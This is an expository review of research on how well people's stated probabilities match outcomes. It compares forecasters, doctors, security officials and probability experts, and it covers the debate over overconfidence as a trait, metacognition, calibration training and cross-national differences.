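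This figure describes only the doctors' most confident judgments, and even these could be useful. If 3% of all coughing patients had pneumonia, a group in which 20% had it would be at almost seven times the usual risk. Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead found that doctors responded sensibly to how well different symptoms predict pneumonia and appeared to use base rates correctly. The doctors therefore had some discrimination despite their terrible calibration.

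Overestimating the chance of a disease can be a sign of underconfidence. Suppose a doctor gives a 30% chance of pneumonia to each patient in a group where 5% have it. The doctor is 70% sure that each patient doesn't have pneumonia, and is right about 95% of them. But a doctor who gives an 88% chance when 20% of the patients have the disease is overconfident.

The evidence on security officials is much more extensive and more recent. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) surveyed 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners, all students at four institutions for advanced military education. In most groups, more than 90% took part. Each official assessed 30 to 40 statements, giving the probability that each was true. One statement was that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. The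 survey collected 63,130 judgments on more than 250 questions.

When security officials gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true 57% of the time, and when they gave a 10% chance, it was true 32% of the time. When they were completely certain, they were wrong in more than a quarter of cases. Their average Brier score was 0.280, worse than the 0.250 they would have gotten by answering 50% to everything, and 68% of the officials scored worse than 0.250.

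The officials gave higher probabilities to true statements than to false ones, so they did know something. Friedman argues that their extreme overconfidence essentially cancelled out this knowledge. But their knowledge was also modest. Their 90% judgments had an average Brier score of about 0.354. If they had said 57% each time instead, they would have scored 0.245, which is hardly better than the 0.25 they would have scored by saying 50%.

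Friedman also found that officials who gave more extreme probabilities tended to have worse Brier scores. In a group that is already overconfident, greater confidence worsens the score by itself, so the surest officials did not necessarily know less. Suppose two equally knowledgeable officials are each right about 60% of the statements they judge, but one is always 70% sure and the other always 90% sure. The second would have the worse Brier score, 0.33 compared with 0.25.

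Part of the problem was that officials tended to believe whatever the question proposed. Friedman asked some officials how likely it was that the militant group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others how likely it was that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The average answers to the two versions should add up to about 100%. Across 280 such questions, the total averaged 110% and was above 100% for 244 of them. The same bias might have raised the doctors' estimates, since they were also judging a single named possibility.

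### Does feedback explain the differences?

| Group | Number of judgments | Stated probability | How often the event occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Weather Bureau forecasters, nearest period | over 16,800 | whole range | within 3 points of the stated probability, on average |
| Amateur bridge players in Warsaw | 2,318 | certain or almost certain | about 75% |
| Doctors judging pneumonia | 1,531 | 88% on average | about 20% |
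| Security officials, numerical answers | 50,408 | 90% | 57% |

Psychologists usually attribute such differences to feedback. A forecaster who predicts rain for tomorrow finds out the next day whether it rained, and makes hundreds of these predictions a year. Expert bridge players have learned the outcome of thousands of contracts. A doctor may never find out what happened to a patient, and an official who judges another country's intentions may wait years to learn whether the judgment was right, or never learn.

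The best support for this explanation comes from *Feedback and the Illusion of Validity in a Medical Clinic*, in which Bushyhead and Christensen-Szalanski report that doctors relied on chest X-rays to diagnose pneumonia but did not order them for every patient who had it. The doctors therefore learned only from the cases their X-rays found. They favoured the signs associated with pneumonia in those cases, which predicted the disease less accurately than the signs associated with it in all patients.

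Suppose that 60 of 100 patients with pneumonia have a fever. A doctor who considers fever an important sign orders X-rays for 50 of the patients with fever but only 10 of the 40 without. The X-rays confirm pneumonia in all 60, of whom 50 (83%) had a fever. Fever now seems more typical of pneumonia than it is, so the doctor has even less reason to X-ray patients without it. More experience of this kind makes the doctor more confident but no more accurate. It is less clear that this explains why doctors overestimated the likelihood of pneumonia overall, since missing cases would make the disease seem rarer.

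Fast, clear feedback is not enough for good calibration, though. The amateurs in Warsaw had usually played for years and found out within minutes whether each contract had succeeded, but they were still poorly calibrated. The forecasters in Salt Lake City in 1951 could see whether it had rained just as easily as those who did so well in 1967. The speed and clarity of feedback do not explain the difference between amateurs and experts, though it may matter that amateurs have had less of it.

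People may have to state a probability before they can learn whether it was a good one. If a bridge player feels that a contract is "pretty safe" and it fails, the player learns about that hand, but not whether "pretty safe" contracts succeed 60% or 90% of the time. To find out, the player would have to write down a number for each contract and count the results. Krawczyk and Wilamowski note that players rarely make such forecasts explicitly. Weather forecasters make them every day, and their employers keep records.

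According to Friedman, most national security bureaucracies do not systematically collect data on the accuracy of their staff's judgments, and every group of officials in the study said feedback on their accuracy was new to them.

Friedman tested a quick substitute by showing 689 randomly selected officials, before the survey, how overconfident earlier participants had been. The description included a calibration curve and the advice that almost everyone would have scored better by being less certain. Officials spent an average of two minutes on it. Their mean Brier score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for 643 officials who did not see it, and Friedman attributes 91% of the improvement to greater caution. The warning that Gigerenzer and colleagues gave their Konstanz students had no detectable effect, so a general warning may work better when it comes with figures from similar people.

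This supports the feedback explanation less than it might seem to. The officials received no feedback on their own judgments, and two minutes of reading cannot have taught them much about probability. They learned to move their answers toward 50%, which helps on a survey where people like them are very overconfident but would make them worse on one where they are not. Even with the advice, their average score was worse than 0.250.

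Feedback may also teach people something that applies only to the exact problem they practised on. *A Sharp Test of the Portability of Expertise* (2016) describes an experiment on auctions, where the winner often pays too much because the highest bidder tends to be whoever overestimated the prize most. Participants learned from experience to bid lower, but when the number of bidders rose, they did not lower their bids enough. They had apparently learned roughly how much to take off in the auctions they knew, without learning why. A forecaster could be well calibrated about rain in the same way, by knowing from long practice what a day with a 70% chance of rain looks like.

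### Base rates, costs and difficulty

The four groups also did very different tasks, so feedback may not fully explain the differences in their calibration. Weather forecasters have records of how often it rains at a given place and time of year. If it rains on 20% of days in June, a forecaster who starts at 20% and moves away from it only for good reasons is unlikely to be badly calibrated. The security officials had no such starting point for statements about defence spending or refugees, because the share that were true depended on the people who wrote the survey.

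The consequences of a mistake differ too. A doctor who misses pneumonia can do far more harm than one who orders an unnecessary X-ray. In principle this should affect the decision to order an X-ray but not the probability the doctor states. A 10% chance of pneumonia is high enough to justify an X-ray, so a doctor can order one without stating a higher probability. But people who don't separate the probability from the decision will overstate the chance of a dangerous disease, as forecasters may have done with rain in Salt Lake City. The clinic study cannot show how much of the doctors' overestimation came from this.

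Christensen-Szalanski and colleagues, in *Two Studies of Good Clinical Judgment*, found that most doctors seemed to have a cut-off. Above a certain probability they acted as though the patient had pneumonia, and below it as though the patient did not. The cut-offs varied a great deal from doctor to doctor, so an observer cannot tell how sure a doctor is from the decision to treat.

Difficulty is probably the most important of these differences, given the hard–easy effect and how hard the security survey was. It would be unfair to conclude that weather forecasters are better judges of probability in general than the officials, because nobody knows how forecasters would have done on questions about Boko Haram.

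Friedman made a more suitable comparison, between the officials and 775 people recruited through the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk, who took the same survey as one of the groups at the US National War College. He also compared the officials with volunteers in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting study on international politics.

| Stated probability | Officials | Mechanical Turk respondents | Good Judgment Project volunteers |
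|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 55% true | 55% true | 75% true |
| 95% | 62% true | 55% true | 85% true |

The officials were about as overconfident as the Mechanical Turk respondents, despite their careers in the subject. They had a small advantage in discrimination at the top of the scale, where their 95% statements were true somewhat more often than their 80% statements. The volunteers look much better than both groups, but they answered different questions, which may have been easier.

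The officials were even more overconfident in their 2,546 forecasts than in their judgments of fact, which is good but not conclusive evidence that trick questions don't explain their overconfidence. Gigerenzer and colleagues objected that general-knowledge quizzes contain too many trick questions, and Friedman's survey may have the same problem, because its questions were not a random sample from a defined population either. But nobody can pick a forecasting question for having a misleading obvious answer, because the answer isn't known yet. One such question was whether Russia and Ukraine would declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022. The evidence is not conclusive because many officials answered the same forecasting questions, so a single surprising event could make all of them look overconfident.

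Real work may give different results from surveys. Friedman cites a study by David Mandel and Alan Barnes, which found that 1,514 forecasts by the Middle East division of Canada's Intelligence Secretariat were underconfident. Another study found that 199 judgments about nuclear proliferation in US intelligence estimates were quite overconfident at first but improved over time. Friedman acknowledges that officials put less effort into a survey than into a real assessment, and the survey measures their first intuitions. Intelligence analysts may also avoid bold claims because being wrong can hurt their careers. The Canadian forecasts may have been easier, which would make underconfidence more likely.

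Few studies have directly tested professionals both inside and outside their own field, and the medical evidence is especially limited. The clinic studies are more than forty years old and concern one disease. Morgan and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of practitioner estimates of probability of diagnosis before and after testing*, asked 553 practitioners in eight US states to estimate the probability of disease in four written scenarios, one of them about pneumonia. This group was much broader, but an expert panel determined the right answers from the medical literature, so the study tests whether practitioners know the published probabilities. It cannot show how often they are right about their own patients when they feel 90% sure.

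### Experts on probability

Knowing a subject and knowing how to state probabilities are separate skills. Security officials have spent their careers on their subject but have little training in stating probabilities. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff tested people with the opposite background. Eight of the participants in their 500-question experiment had read the research on calibration. These "probability experts" were Lichtenstein and Fischhoff themselves, two of their research assistants and four other psychologists who studied probability judgments. They had no special knowledge of the questions.

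| | Untrained (12 people) | Trained in calibration (15 people) | Probability experts (8 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportion correct | 0.684 | 0.667 | 0.750 |
| Overconfidence score | 0.057 | −0.029 | −0.068 |
| Calibration error | 0.0118 | 0.0055 | 0.0100 |
| Share of answers given at 100% | 22.4% | 9.6% | 7.7% |
| Share of those answers that were right | 85% | 96% | 97% |

All eight experts were underconfident. Their calibration error did not differ significantly in size from the untrained group's, but it was in the opposite direction. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff think the experts were so determined to avoid overconfidence that they overcorrected. The researchers had no earlier results for these eight, but they had once tested 19 employees of a research institute, including similar psychologists who knew nothing about calibration, and found that group severely overconfident.

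The experts were right more often than the untrained people, but their average confidence was lower (68% compared with 74%), so an observer who relied on confidence would have trusted the wrong group.

The experts' knowledge of probability helped in some ways. They adjusted better to difficulty and were almost always right when they said they were certain. But they often failed to notice what they knew. Five of them gave 50% as their confidence, meaning a pure guess, on 19% of the easy questions, but got 65% of those right.

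According to Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, a person who wanted to do better would have to think, "I'm fairly sure of this, but it looks like a hard question, so I should lower my confidence." They found this unnatural, and neither had consciously done it, although both were better than the average expert at adjusting to difficulty. Weather forecasters have less need of this second step because they know whether a forecast is for tonight or tomorrow night, and they have seen how much less accurate forecasts further ahead turn out to be.

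The study tested only eight experts, two of whom designed the test, so it is weak evidence about how good such people are in general. But the experts understood the common errors and still could not fully correct their own.

### What a credential tells an observer

A professional credential is better evidence of knowledge than of accurate probabilities, and it can be poor evidence of either. Lichtenstein and colleagues describe a 1962 study in which the psychologist Stuart Oskamp asked 21 experienced clinical psychologists, 23 trainees and 28 undergraduates to look at 200 personality-test profiles of hospital patients and judge whether each patient was there for psychiatric or medical reasons. All three groups were generally overconfident, the undergraduates most of all. But after a short lesson in a few simple rules, undergraduates were as accurate as the best of the experienced psychologists.

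People's own claims to expertise don't reliably predict their later performance. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe the correlation as modest and consider this one of the great challenges of using experts.

Professionals who express confidence in the same words can also differ widely in accuracy. In 1906 W. Ernest Cooke, the government astronomer for Western Australia, published results for 1,951 weather predictions, each with a number showing Cooke's confidence. Those rated "almost certain to be verified" were right 98.5% of the time, and those rated "doubtful" 78.7% of the time. In Friedman's study, statements that security officials called "almost certain" were true 68% of the time, less often than Cooke's doubtful predictions. This comparison doesn't show who was better at an equally hard task.

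An observer who takes an official's 90% at face value can give it far too much weight. Under the pooling rule that weights each answer by the logarithm of its odds, a 90% judgment gets a weight of about 2.2. If such judgments are right only 57% of the time, the weight should be about 0.28, so the official's answer has nearly eight times as much influence as it should. But this discount shouldn't be applied to every official, since the Canadian intelligence forecasts were underconfident.

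An expert's credential is most useful when it comes with a record of probabilities they gave for the same kind of event under the same conditions. In 1968, an observer could take a US forecaster's "70% chance of rain" more or less literally, because the Weather Bureau had checked many thousands of such forecasts. The observer had much less reason to take the same forecaster literally on the range of tomorrow's temperature, and almost none on the outcome of an election. Doctors and security officials rarely have such records, so an observer would have to collect one before knowing how often they are right when they say they are "90% sure."

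## The same people tested on different tasks

An observer who wants to correct people's confidence rarely has their record on the exact task that matters. But if some people are more confident than others on every task, the observer could measure their overconfidence on questions with known answers and use it to correct their confidence on other tasks.

Psychologists disagree about whether a person's calibration on one task predicts their calibration on another. A person's average confidence carries over fairly well from task to task. The gap between their confidence and their accuracy carries over less reliably, and so does how well their confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones.

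### Baseball, puzzles and body weights

In *Is overconfidence an individual difference?*, Li, Hale and Moore (2025) tested 381 baseball fans on three tasks of ten items each. The fans predicted the winners of Major League games, tried to solve difficult visual puzzles with eight possible answers each, and guessed the weights of people in photographs. A guess within 10 pounds counted as right. The researchers included baseball because laypeople in a pretest had picked sports forecasting as the setting most likely to reveal stable overconfidence.

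After each task, the fans estimated their own score and the average score of everyone in the study. They also set 11 sliders to show what percentage of participants they thought had earned each score from 0 to 10. Li and colleagues used these answers to measure the three forms of overconfidence Moore and Healy had distinguished. Overestimation was a fan's estimated score minus their actual score. Overplacement was how far above average the fan claimed to be, minus how far above average the fan actually was. Overprecision was the actual variance of everyone's scores minus the variance of the distribution the fan had set with the sliders.

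| Correlation between tasks | Baseball and puzzles | Baseball and weights | Puzzles and weights | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overestimation | 0.22 | 0.15 | −0.01 | 0.12 |
| Overplacement | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Overprecision | above 0.6 | above 0.6 | above 0.6 | 0.68 |

A correlation of 0.12 is almost useless for correcting anyone's confidence. If a fan's overestimation on one task is a full standard deviation above average, the best guess for their overestimation on another task is only 0.12 standard deviations above average.

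Ten months later, 138 of the fans took the tests again, with new baseball games but the same puzzles and photographs. They also did a fourth task, in which they saw ten heavily blurred images for a quarter of a second each and chose between two descriptions, such as a chimpanzee or a baseball player.

| Task | Average estimated score | Average actual score | Overestimation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 5.18 | 1.59 | 3.59 |
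| Baseball | 5.08 | 4.85 | 0.23 |
| Puzzles | 3.99 | 4.29 | −0.30 |
| Blurred images | 2.36 | 5.57 | −3.21 |

The same people overestimated their scores by more than three points on the task about weights and underestimated them by more than three on the blurred images. They thought they had done much worse on the images than random guessing, which would have got about five right. Someone who saw only the results for weights and lowered their other estimates by the same amount would have doubled the error on the images.

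People's scores on all nine measures of overconfidence (three forms of overconfidence, each measured on three tasks) correlated over the ten months, at between 0.17 and 0.46. These correlations are low for a trait. Their scores on questionnaires about narcissism and open-minded thinking correlated at 0.73 and 0.71 over the same period.

People's scores were not much more consistent over a shorter gap. In another of the studies, 135 football fans predicted ten games one weekend and ten more the next. Overestimation correlated at 0.29 between the two weeks, overplacement at 0.21 and overprecision at 0.49. By comparison, standard measures of personality traits such as extraversion correlate above 0.9 over a week.

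### What the 0.68 measures

The high correlation for overprecision, 0.68, is weaker evidence of a trait than it looks, because it partly reflects how Li and colleagues defined the measure. They subtracted each fan's stated variance from the actual variance of the scores, which is a single number for the whole group for each task (about 2.40 for baseball, 4.62 for the puzzles and 2.37 for the weights). Subtracting every fan's stated variance from the same number doesn't change the size of the correlation, so 0.68 is just the correlation between the fans' stated variances. It shows that fans who spread their sliders widely for one task also did so for the others, but not that they made the same error each time.

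Suppose a fan draws a distribution with a variance of 3 for both baseball and the puzzles. The baseball distribution is a little too wide, with an overprecision of −0.60, and the puzzle distribution is too narrow, with an overprecision of 1.62. If each fan's variance were the same on both tasks, the correlation between the tasks would be 1, even though some fans would be too unsure about baseball and too sure about the puzzles.

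The real fans behaved somewhat like this. Their average stated variance stayed between 5.2 and 5.6 on all three tasks, although actual scores varied almost twice as much on the puzzles as on the other two. On average they were also too unsure on every task, so they typically showed underprecision.

The measure also differs from an annotator's claim to be 90% sure of a label. The fans used the sliders to describe other people's scores, about which they may have known little. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this is unconventional.

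### Different ways of asking how sure someone is

If people have a general level of certainty, it should show up however a researcher asks about it. To test this, Li and colleagues gave the blurred images to 242 new people, who estimated their own scores and then expressed their certainty about the estimate in four ways. They rated on a 7-point scale how sure they were of being within one point of their true score. They could bet any part of a $1 bonus on being that close. They gave a range they were 90% sure contained their score, and drew a probability distribution over all possible scores.

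The four measures had an average correlation of only 0.11. Li and colleagues also simulated rational people who derived all four answers from a single belief about their score. With a realistic amount of random noise added, the simulated answers still correlated at 0.46 on average. Twenty-seven academics and other researchers also predicted much closer agreement than the study found. Li and colleagues concluded that most people have only a vague feeling of certainty and improvise an answer to each question, so small changes in wording or context can change the answer a lot.

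The simulation may have set too high a standard. Its imaginary people ranged from near certainty to having almost no idea of their score, and measures agree more easily when people differ that much. But the bets also suggest that people were not working from a clear probability. Someone who wants to win as much as possible on average should bet the whole dollar if the chance of winning is above 50% and nothing if it is below. Only 40 people bet the whole dollar and 56 bet nothing. The other 146 bet something in between, though some of them may just have disliked risk.

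The same four measures agreed slightly better among 163 basketball fans who predicted the winner and margin of a championship game (average correlation 0.20), perhaps because the fans cared more about the subject. Ratings, bets and plain numerical probabilities were fairly consistent with one another. But the width of a fan's 90% range was almost unrelated to the size of their bet (correlation −0.03) or the variance of their probability distribution (−0.06). A correction learned from a person's answers in one format therefore may not work for their answers in another.

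Questionnaires were not a good substitute for a record either. In the baseball study, people who scored high on actively open-minded thinking (a willingness to weigh evidence against one's own views) drew narrower distributions than others. In the basketball study, similar people gave wider ranges. Men rated themselves higher relative to other participants than women did on baseball, puzzles and weights. Men also scored higher on baseball and puzzles, so they overplaced themselves more than women did only on the weights.

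### The case for a stable trait

Klayman and colleagues found more consistency, reporting correlations of around 0.5 between people's overconfidence on different tests, such as estimating life expectancy in various countries. Li and colleagues contrast this with earlier studies of less similar tasks, which found a correlation of 0.3 between a general-knowledge quiz and an eyewitness memory test, and of 0.07 to 0.24 between a quiz and sliding pennies into a target. Overconfidence may carry over better between similar tests.

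Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2023), in *Individual Differences in Overconfidence*, accept that single measures correlate only modestly with each other. They argue that researchers should treat overconfidence like other traits, by combining many imperfect measures and looking for what they share. When they did this, they found a "core overconfidence" that lasted over both short and long periods and was common to all three forms.

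This conflicts with the baseball results less than it seems to. Suppose that overestimation correlates at 0.12 between any two tasks. The average over ten tasks would then correlate at about 0.58 with the average over ten others, which is fairly good evidence of a trait. But the average over ten tasks would correlate at only about 0.26 with overestimation on a single new task, and even a perfect measure of the trait would reach only 0.35. So the trait could be real, but measuring it would still be of little help in deciding how far to correct a person's estimate on the next task.

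Binnendyk and Pennycook (2024), in a paper also titled *Individual differences in overconfidence*, make a different objection, that subtracting accuracy from confidence may mostly add noise. A fan's score for predicting ten football games depends largely on luck. All of that luck goes into the measure of overestimation and weakens its correlation with other measures.

The football study shows how large this effect can be, because the fans' confidence was a good deal more stable than their overestimation suggests. Their estimates of their own scores correlated at 0.46 between the two weeks, and their actual scores at only 0.14. If confidence is unrelated to accuracy and the two vary by equal amounts, which was roughly true here, the correlation for overestimation should be the average of the two, or 0.30. Li and colleagues observed 0.29.

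Binnendyk and Pennycook devised the blurred-image task to get around this problem. The images are so hard to make out that people's estimates have little to do with how well they did, so differences between the estimates mostly reflect differences in confidence. The two camps then agreed on the critical tests and recorded their predictions before running a joint experiment, reported in *Is Overconfidence a Trait?* They tested 942 American adults on new tasks in which performance was apparently random, and found that people who were more confident on one task were reliably more confident on the others. They concluded that overconfidence "might be a trait".

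Li and colleagues took part in the joint experiment but still have doubts. Participants stated their confidence on every task as a probability for each item, so the correlations may partly show that they used the same scale in the same way. Li and colleagues also insist that a measure of overconfidence must, by definition, take accuracy into account.

Each argument seems right for a different kind of task. When performance is pure luck, everyone has the same expected score, so whoever is more confident is also more overconfident, and subtracting the actual score from confidence only adds noise. But on a task that takes skill, a more confident person may be better at it. An observer who knows only that an annotator tends to be confident therefore cannot tell whether the annotator is overconfident or more skilled.

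### Average confidence and metacognitive efficiency

Laboratory studies of metacognition, people's ability to monitor their own thinking, avoid some of these problems. Participants typically make a hundred or more simple choices and rate their confidence after each one, so a few lucky answers matter much less than on a ten-item quiz. Researchers can also separate a person's average confidence from their discrimination, which is how well their confidence distinguishes their right answers from their wrong ones.

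They usually measure discrimination with metacognitive efficiency, which takes into account how good the person is at the task. The calculation starts with *d′*, a measure of how well the person can tell the two options apart. The researcher then looks at how well the person's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and works out what *d′* someone with ideal confidence ratings would need in order to produce the same separation. This second number is called meta-*d′*, and efficiency is the ratio:

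```
metacognitive efficiency = meta-d′ / d′
```

For example, if a person has a *d′* of 1.5 but a meta-*d′* of 1.2, their efficiency is 0.8, because they lose some of the information behind their choices when they rate their confidence. The ratio can also exceed 1 when a person learns something after choosing, such as that they pressed the wrong key.

Benwell, Mohr and colleagues (2022), in *Psychiatrically relevant signatures of domain-general decision-making and metacognition in the general population*, asked 473 people to judge which of two boxes contained more dots and which of two countries had more inhabitants. The tendency to give high or low confidence ratings correlated at 0.52 between the tasks, so people who were more confident about dots tended to be more confident about populations. Metacognitive efficiency, which measures how well confidence distinguishes a person's right answers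 from their wrong ones, correlated at only 0.09, so a person's efficiency on one task barely predicted their efficiency on the other.

This contrast may be partly due to measurement, since an average of many ratings is easier to estimate precisely than a ratio of two uncertain quantities. Benwell and colleagues give the same warning.

*Metacognitive biases in anxiety-depression and compulsivity extend across perception and memory* (Seow, Fleming and Hauser, 2025) came closer to separating confidence from skill. Its 327 participants compared numbers of dots in one task and remembered pictures of animals in the other, with 150 trials of each. The computer made the task harder when a person did well and easier when they did badly, so everyone was right about 71 or 72% of the time. Participants rated their confidence from 50 to 100%.

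Average confidence correlated at 0.65 between the two tasks. Because accuracy was nearly the same for everyone, people with higher average confidence were also more overconfident. This is better evidence for a stable tendency towards overconfidence than the baseball study could provide, though people did both tasks in the same sitting and used the same scale. Efficiency correlated at only 0.11, with a 95% interval from −0.10 to 0.31.

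An observer could use a correlation of 0.65 to partly correct a person's stated confidence. A person whose confidence on the dots was one standard deviation above average was about 8 percentage points surer than average. The best prediction is that the same person would be about 4 points surer than average about the animals. Since accuracy was the same for everyone, the observer could subtract those 4 points from that person's stated confidence. But outside the laboratory nobody adjusts the difficulty for each person, so the extra confidence might reflect real skill.

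The mood and habits of mind behind these differences may also have little to do with accuracy. In both studies, people with more symptoms of anxiety and depression were less confident but no less accurate. In Benwell and colleagues' study, people with more compulsive behaviour and intrusive thoughts were more confident despite being less accurate.

Other evidence suggests that efficiency carries over better than this. *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?* tested 181 students on four tasks of 40 trials each: remembering pairs of words, answering general-knowledge questions, comparing numbers of dots, and sorting and adding up a short string of letters and numbers. The researchers estimated the correlations in efficiency between tasks in two ways. The simpler was to calculate each student's efficiency on each task and correlate the results, but 40 trials give a very rough estimate for any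 one student. The other was to use a hierarchical model, which estimates all the students together and allows for the uncertainty about each of them.

| Study | Tasks | Correlation in average confidence | Correlation in metacognitive efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?* | Four tasks | 0.19 to 0.39 | 0.05 to 0.25 (simple), 0.28 to 0.69 (hierarchical) |
| Benwell and colleagues | Dots and populations | 0.52 | 0.09 (simple) |
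| Seow and colleagues | Dots and animals | 0.65 | 0.11 (hierarchical) |

In the hierarchical model, five of the six correlations in efficiency were clearly above zero. The researchers' simulations suggest that this model is more accurate with only 40 trials, so the simple correlations are probably too low. But the estimates are imprecise. The highest, 0.69 between dots and general knowledge, has an interval from 0.36 to 0.94. Before collecting the data, the researchers had planned to measure discrimination with the area under the type 2 ROC curve, but they changed to efficiency because the tasks differed in difficulty.

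The hierarchical results do not necessarily contradict those of Seow and colleagues. The weakest correlation among the students, 0.28, was between dots and word memory, the pair most like the tasks Seow and colleagues used, and the intervals around the two estimates overlap. The results for dots and general knowledge are harder to reconcile with the 0.09 that Benwell and colleagues found for a similar pair. The researchers who tested the students suggest that efficiency carries over when people can easily see how hard each item is in both tasks, as they can with dots and questions about famous people. If so, efficiency should carry over less to tasks where difficulty is hard to see.

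### Does calibration training carry over?

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff improved people's calibration by giving them detailed feedback, but the improvement carried over only partly to related tasks.

In *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, Stone and Opel (2000) studied what different kinds of training improve. They showed 84 students 100 slides of artworks, half easy and half hard, and asked for the probability that each work came from the later of two periods. Some students then spent a few minutes with an experimenter going over a graph of their own calibration. Others heard a half-hour lecture on art history, and the rest received no training. All the students then judged 100 new slides.

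| Before → after training | Calibration feedback | Art-history lecture | No training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard slides: correct | 56% → 58% | 57% → 71% | 58% → 60% |
| Hard slides: overconfidence score | 0.19 → 0.11 | 0.18 → 0.18 | 0.19 → 0.17 |
| Easy slides: correct | 73% → 75% | 74% → 81% | 75% → 79% |
| Easy slides: overconfidence score | 0.04 → −0.02 | 0.04 → 0.11 | 0.05 → 0.02 |

The feedback reduced overconfidence without improving discrimination, whereas the lecture improved discrimination but made students more overconfident on the easy slides. After the lecture, their average confidence rose by about 15 percentage points on the hard slides, where accuracy rose by 14, and by about 14 points on the easy slides, where accuracy rose by only 7. They seem to have felt equally well informed about every slide.

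The feedback group made a similar but milder mistake in the other direction. They lowered their confidence by about 6 points on the hard slides, where they had been very overconfident, and by about 4 on the easy slides, where they had needed little correction and ended up slightly underconfident. They seem to have mainly learned to give lower numbers.

Giving people feedback on their discrimination does not seem to improve it. Stone and Opel describe a 1992 experiment by Benson and Önkal in which people forecast football games. Feedback about calibration made the forecasters better calibrated, but feedback about discrimination did not improve their forecasts. To discriminate better, people probably need to learn more about the subject.

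Carpenter, Sherman and colleagues (2019), in *Domain-General Enhancements of Metacognitive Ability Through Adaptive Training*, tested whether training on one subject helps with another, which neither experiment above did. Over eight sessions of 270 trials, people judged which of two images was brighter and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. Twenty-nine earned points for confidence that matched their accuracy, and 32 earned points for doing well at the task. Before and after the training, everyone also took a memory test, which nobody had trained on.

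The confidence score, which was one minus the Brier score, rose in the first group and fell in the second. The first group improved by about as much on the memory test as on the brightness task, so the training apparently carried over to a different kind of judgment. People who started with low scores gained the most.

It is less clear what carried over, because people could have raised their scores on both the brightness task and the memory test just by giving higher ratings. Carpenter and colleagues kept accuracy at around 75% on most of the tasks, and calculated the score by converting the four ratings to probabilities of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Someone who is right 75% of the time and always chooses 2 ("low confidence") would score about 0.64. If they always chose 3 ("high confidence"), they would score about 0.81 with no more insight into which answers were right. The lowest rating was never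 a good choice, because it counted as a probability of 0 and even a blind guess is right half the time.

The first group started giving higher ratings in the first session. Their metacognitive efficiency rose more slowly over the eight sessions, and simulations by Carpenter and colleagues showed that higher ratings alone could not have caused that rise. People therefore seem to have gained some real insight into their brightness judgments. But when the researchers looked at efficiency and average confidence separately, the evidence was inconclusive on whether either increase had carried over to memory. Efficiency on the memory test was already high at the start, which left little room for improvement.

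Much longer experience with feedback doesn't guarantee accurate self-assessment. *Overconfidence persists despite years of accurate, precise, public, and continuous feedback* surveyed 3,388 tournament chess players with an average of almost 19 years of experience. They were overconfident about their skill even though they had official ratings based on their results.

Forecasting tournaments give more encouraging results. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen, Mellers and Tetlock, 2016) compared volunteers in the Good Judgment Project who had less than an hour of training in probability judgment with volunteers who had none. Over four years of tournaments, the trained volunteers' Brier scores were consistently 6 to 11% better. The questions covered many topics in international politics, so the volunteers were not just repeating answers they had practised.

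The training also taught people how to use base rates and other evidence, so some of the improvement may have come from better forecasts rather than better calibration. All the questions were about world events, so the tournaments cannot show whether a trained forecaster's "80%" is any easier to interpret when it is about a medical diagnosis or a piece of computer code.

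## Quiz confidence in China, Japan, the United States and other countries

Psychologists have found large differences in overconfidence between countries, but these depend on the task and on how researchers measure confidence. Some studies have found the opposite of others. A person's average confidence carries over fairly well from one task to another, but a correction based on how overconfident people in a country are on one quiz may not work for other tasks.

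As Yates, Zhu and colleagues (1989) recount in *Probability Judgment Accuracy*, the psychologist Lawrence Phillips noticed in the 1960s that students from Asia in studies in the United States seemed to state different probabilities from other students. He and George Wright later tested this in England using two-choice general-knowledge questions. Participants from Hong Kong, Malaysia and Indonesia were more overconfident than British participants. The difference appeared whether the questions were in English or in participants' own languages, and among managers and clerks as well as students.

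*Over/Under Confidence* (Burns and Luo, 2014) describes Wright's explanation that Asians tend towards "black-and-white" thinking, in which a thing is either certain or completely uncertain, while Westerners think in degrees of probability. The early studies could not rule out the simpler explanation that the Asian participants found the questions harder. The hard–easy effect alone would then have made them look more overconfident.

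### China, the United States and Japan

To deal with this problem, Yates and colleagues picked 29 questions that they expected to be equally hard in China and the United States, such as whether potatoes grow better in warm or cool climates. They tested 62 people in Beijing, mostly psychology students, and 44 students at the University of Michigan. The Beijing group got 68.1% of the answers right and the Michigan group got 67.6%. The researchers also gave a longer quiz to 92 students at Hokkaido University in Japan, and used sets of 29 questions from it for comparison.

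| Median participant | China | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportion correct | 0.690 | 0.655 | 0.655 |
| Overconfidence score | 0.134 | 0.072 | 0.084 |
| Mean confidence when right minus mean confidence when wrong | 0.117 | 0.089 | 0.099 |
| Brier score | 0.221 | 0.212 | 0.209 |

The Chinese participants were almost twice as overconfident as the Americans. They said they were 100% sure of 47.7% of their answers, and about 83% of those were right, compared with about 55% of their other answers. Their confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than the Americans' did, which roughly made up for their worse calibration, and Brier scores did not differ significantly between the three countries.

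The measure of discrimination in the table slightly favors people who use the ends of the scale. Spreading ratings more widely increases the gap between ratings for right and wrong answers, even if the person is no better at telling them apart. Resolution avoids this problem because it uses the ratings only to sort answers into groups. The Chinese participants also had better resolution than the Americans, though not significantly better than the Japanese.

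The Japanese students did not differ reliably from the Americans on any of the measures, which makes it hard to explain the Chinese results by a way of thinking common to East Asia. Yates and colleagues suggested that life in technologically oriented societies such as Japan, Britain and the United States might demand more precision about probabilities, but they had no direct evidence for this. Their Chinese participants were also a small, highly selected group from the 1980s, who may have little in common with people in China today.

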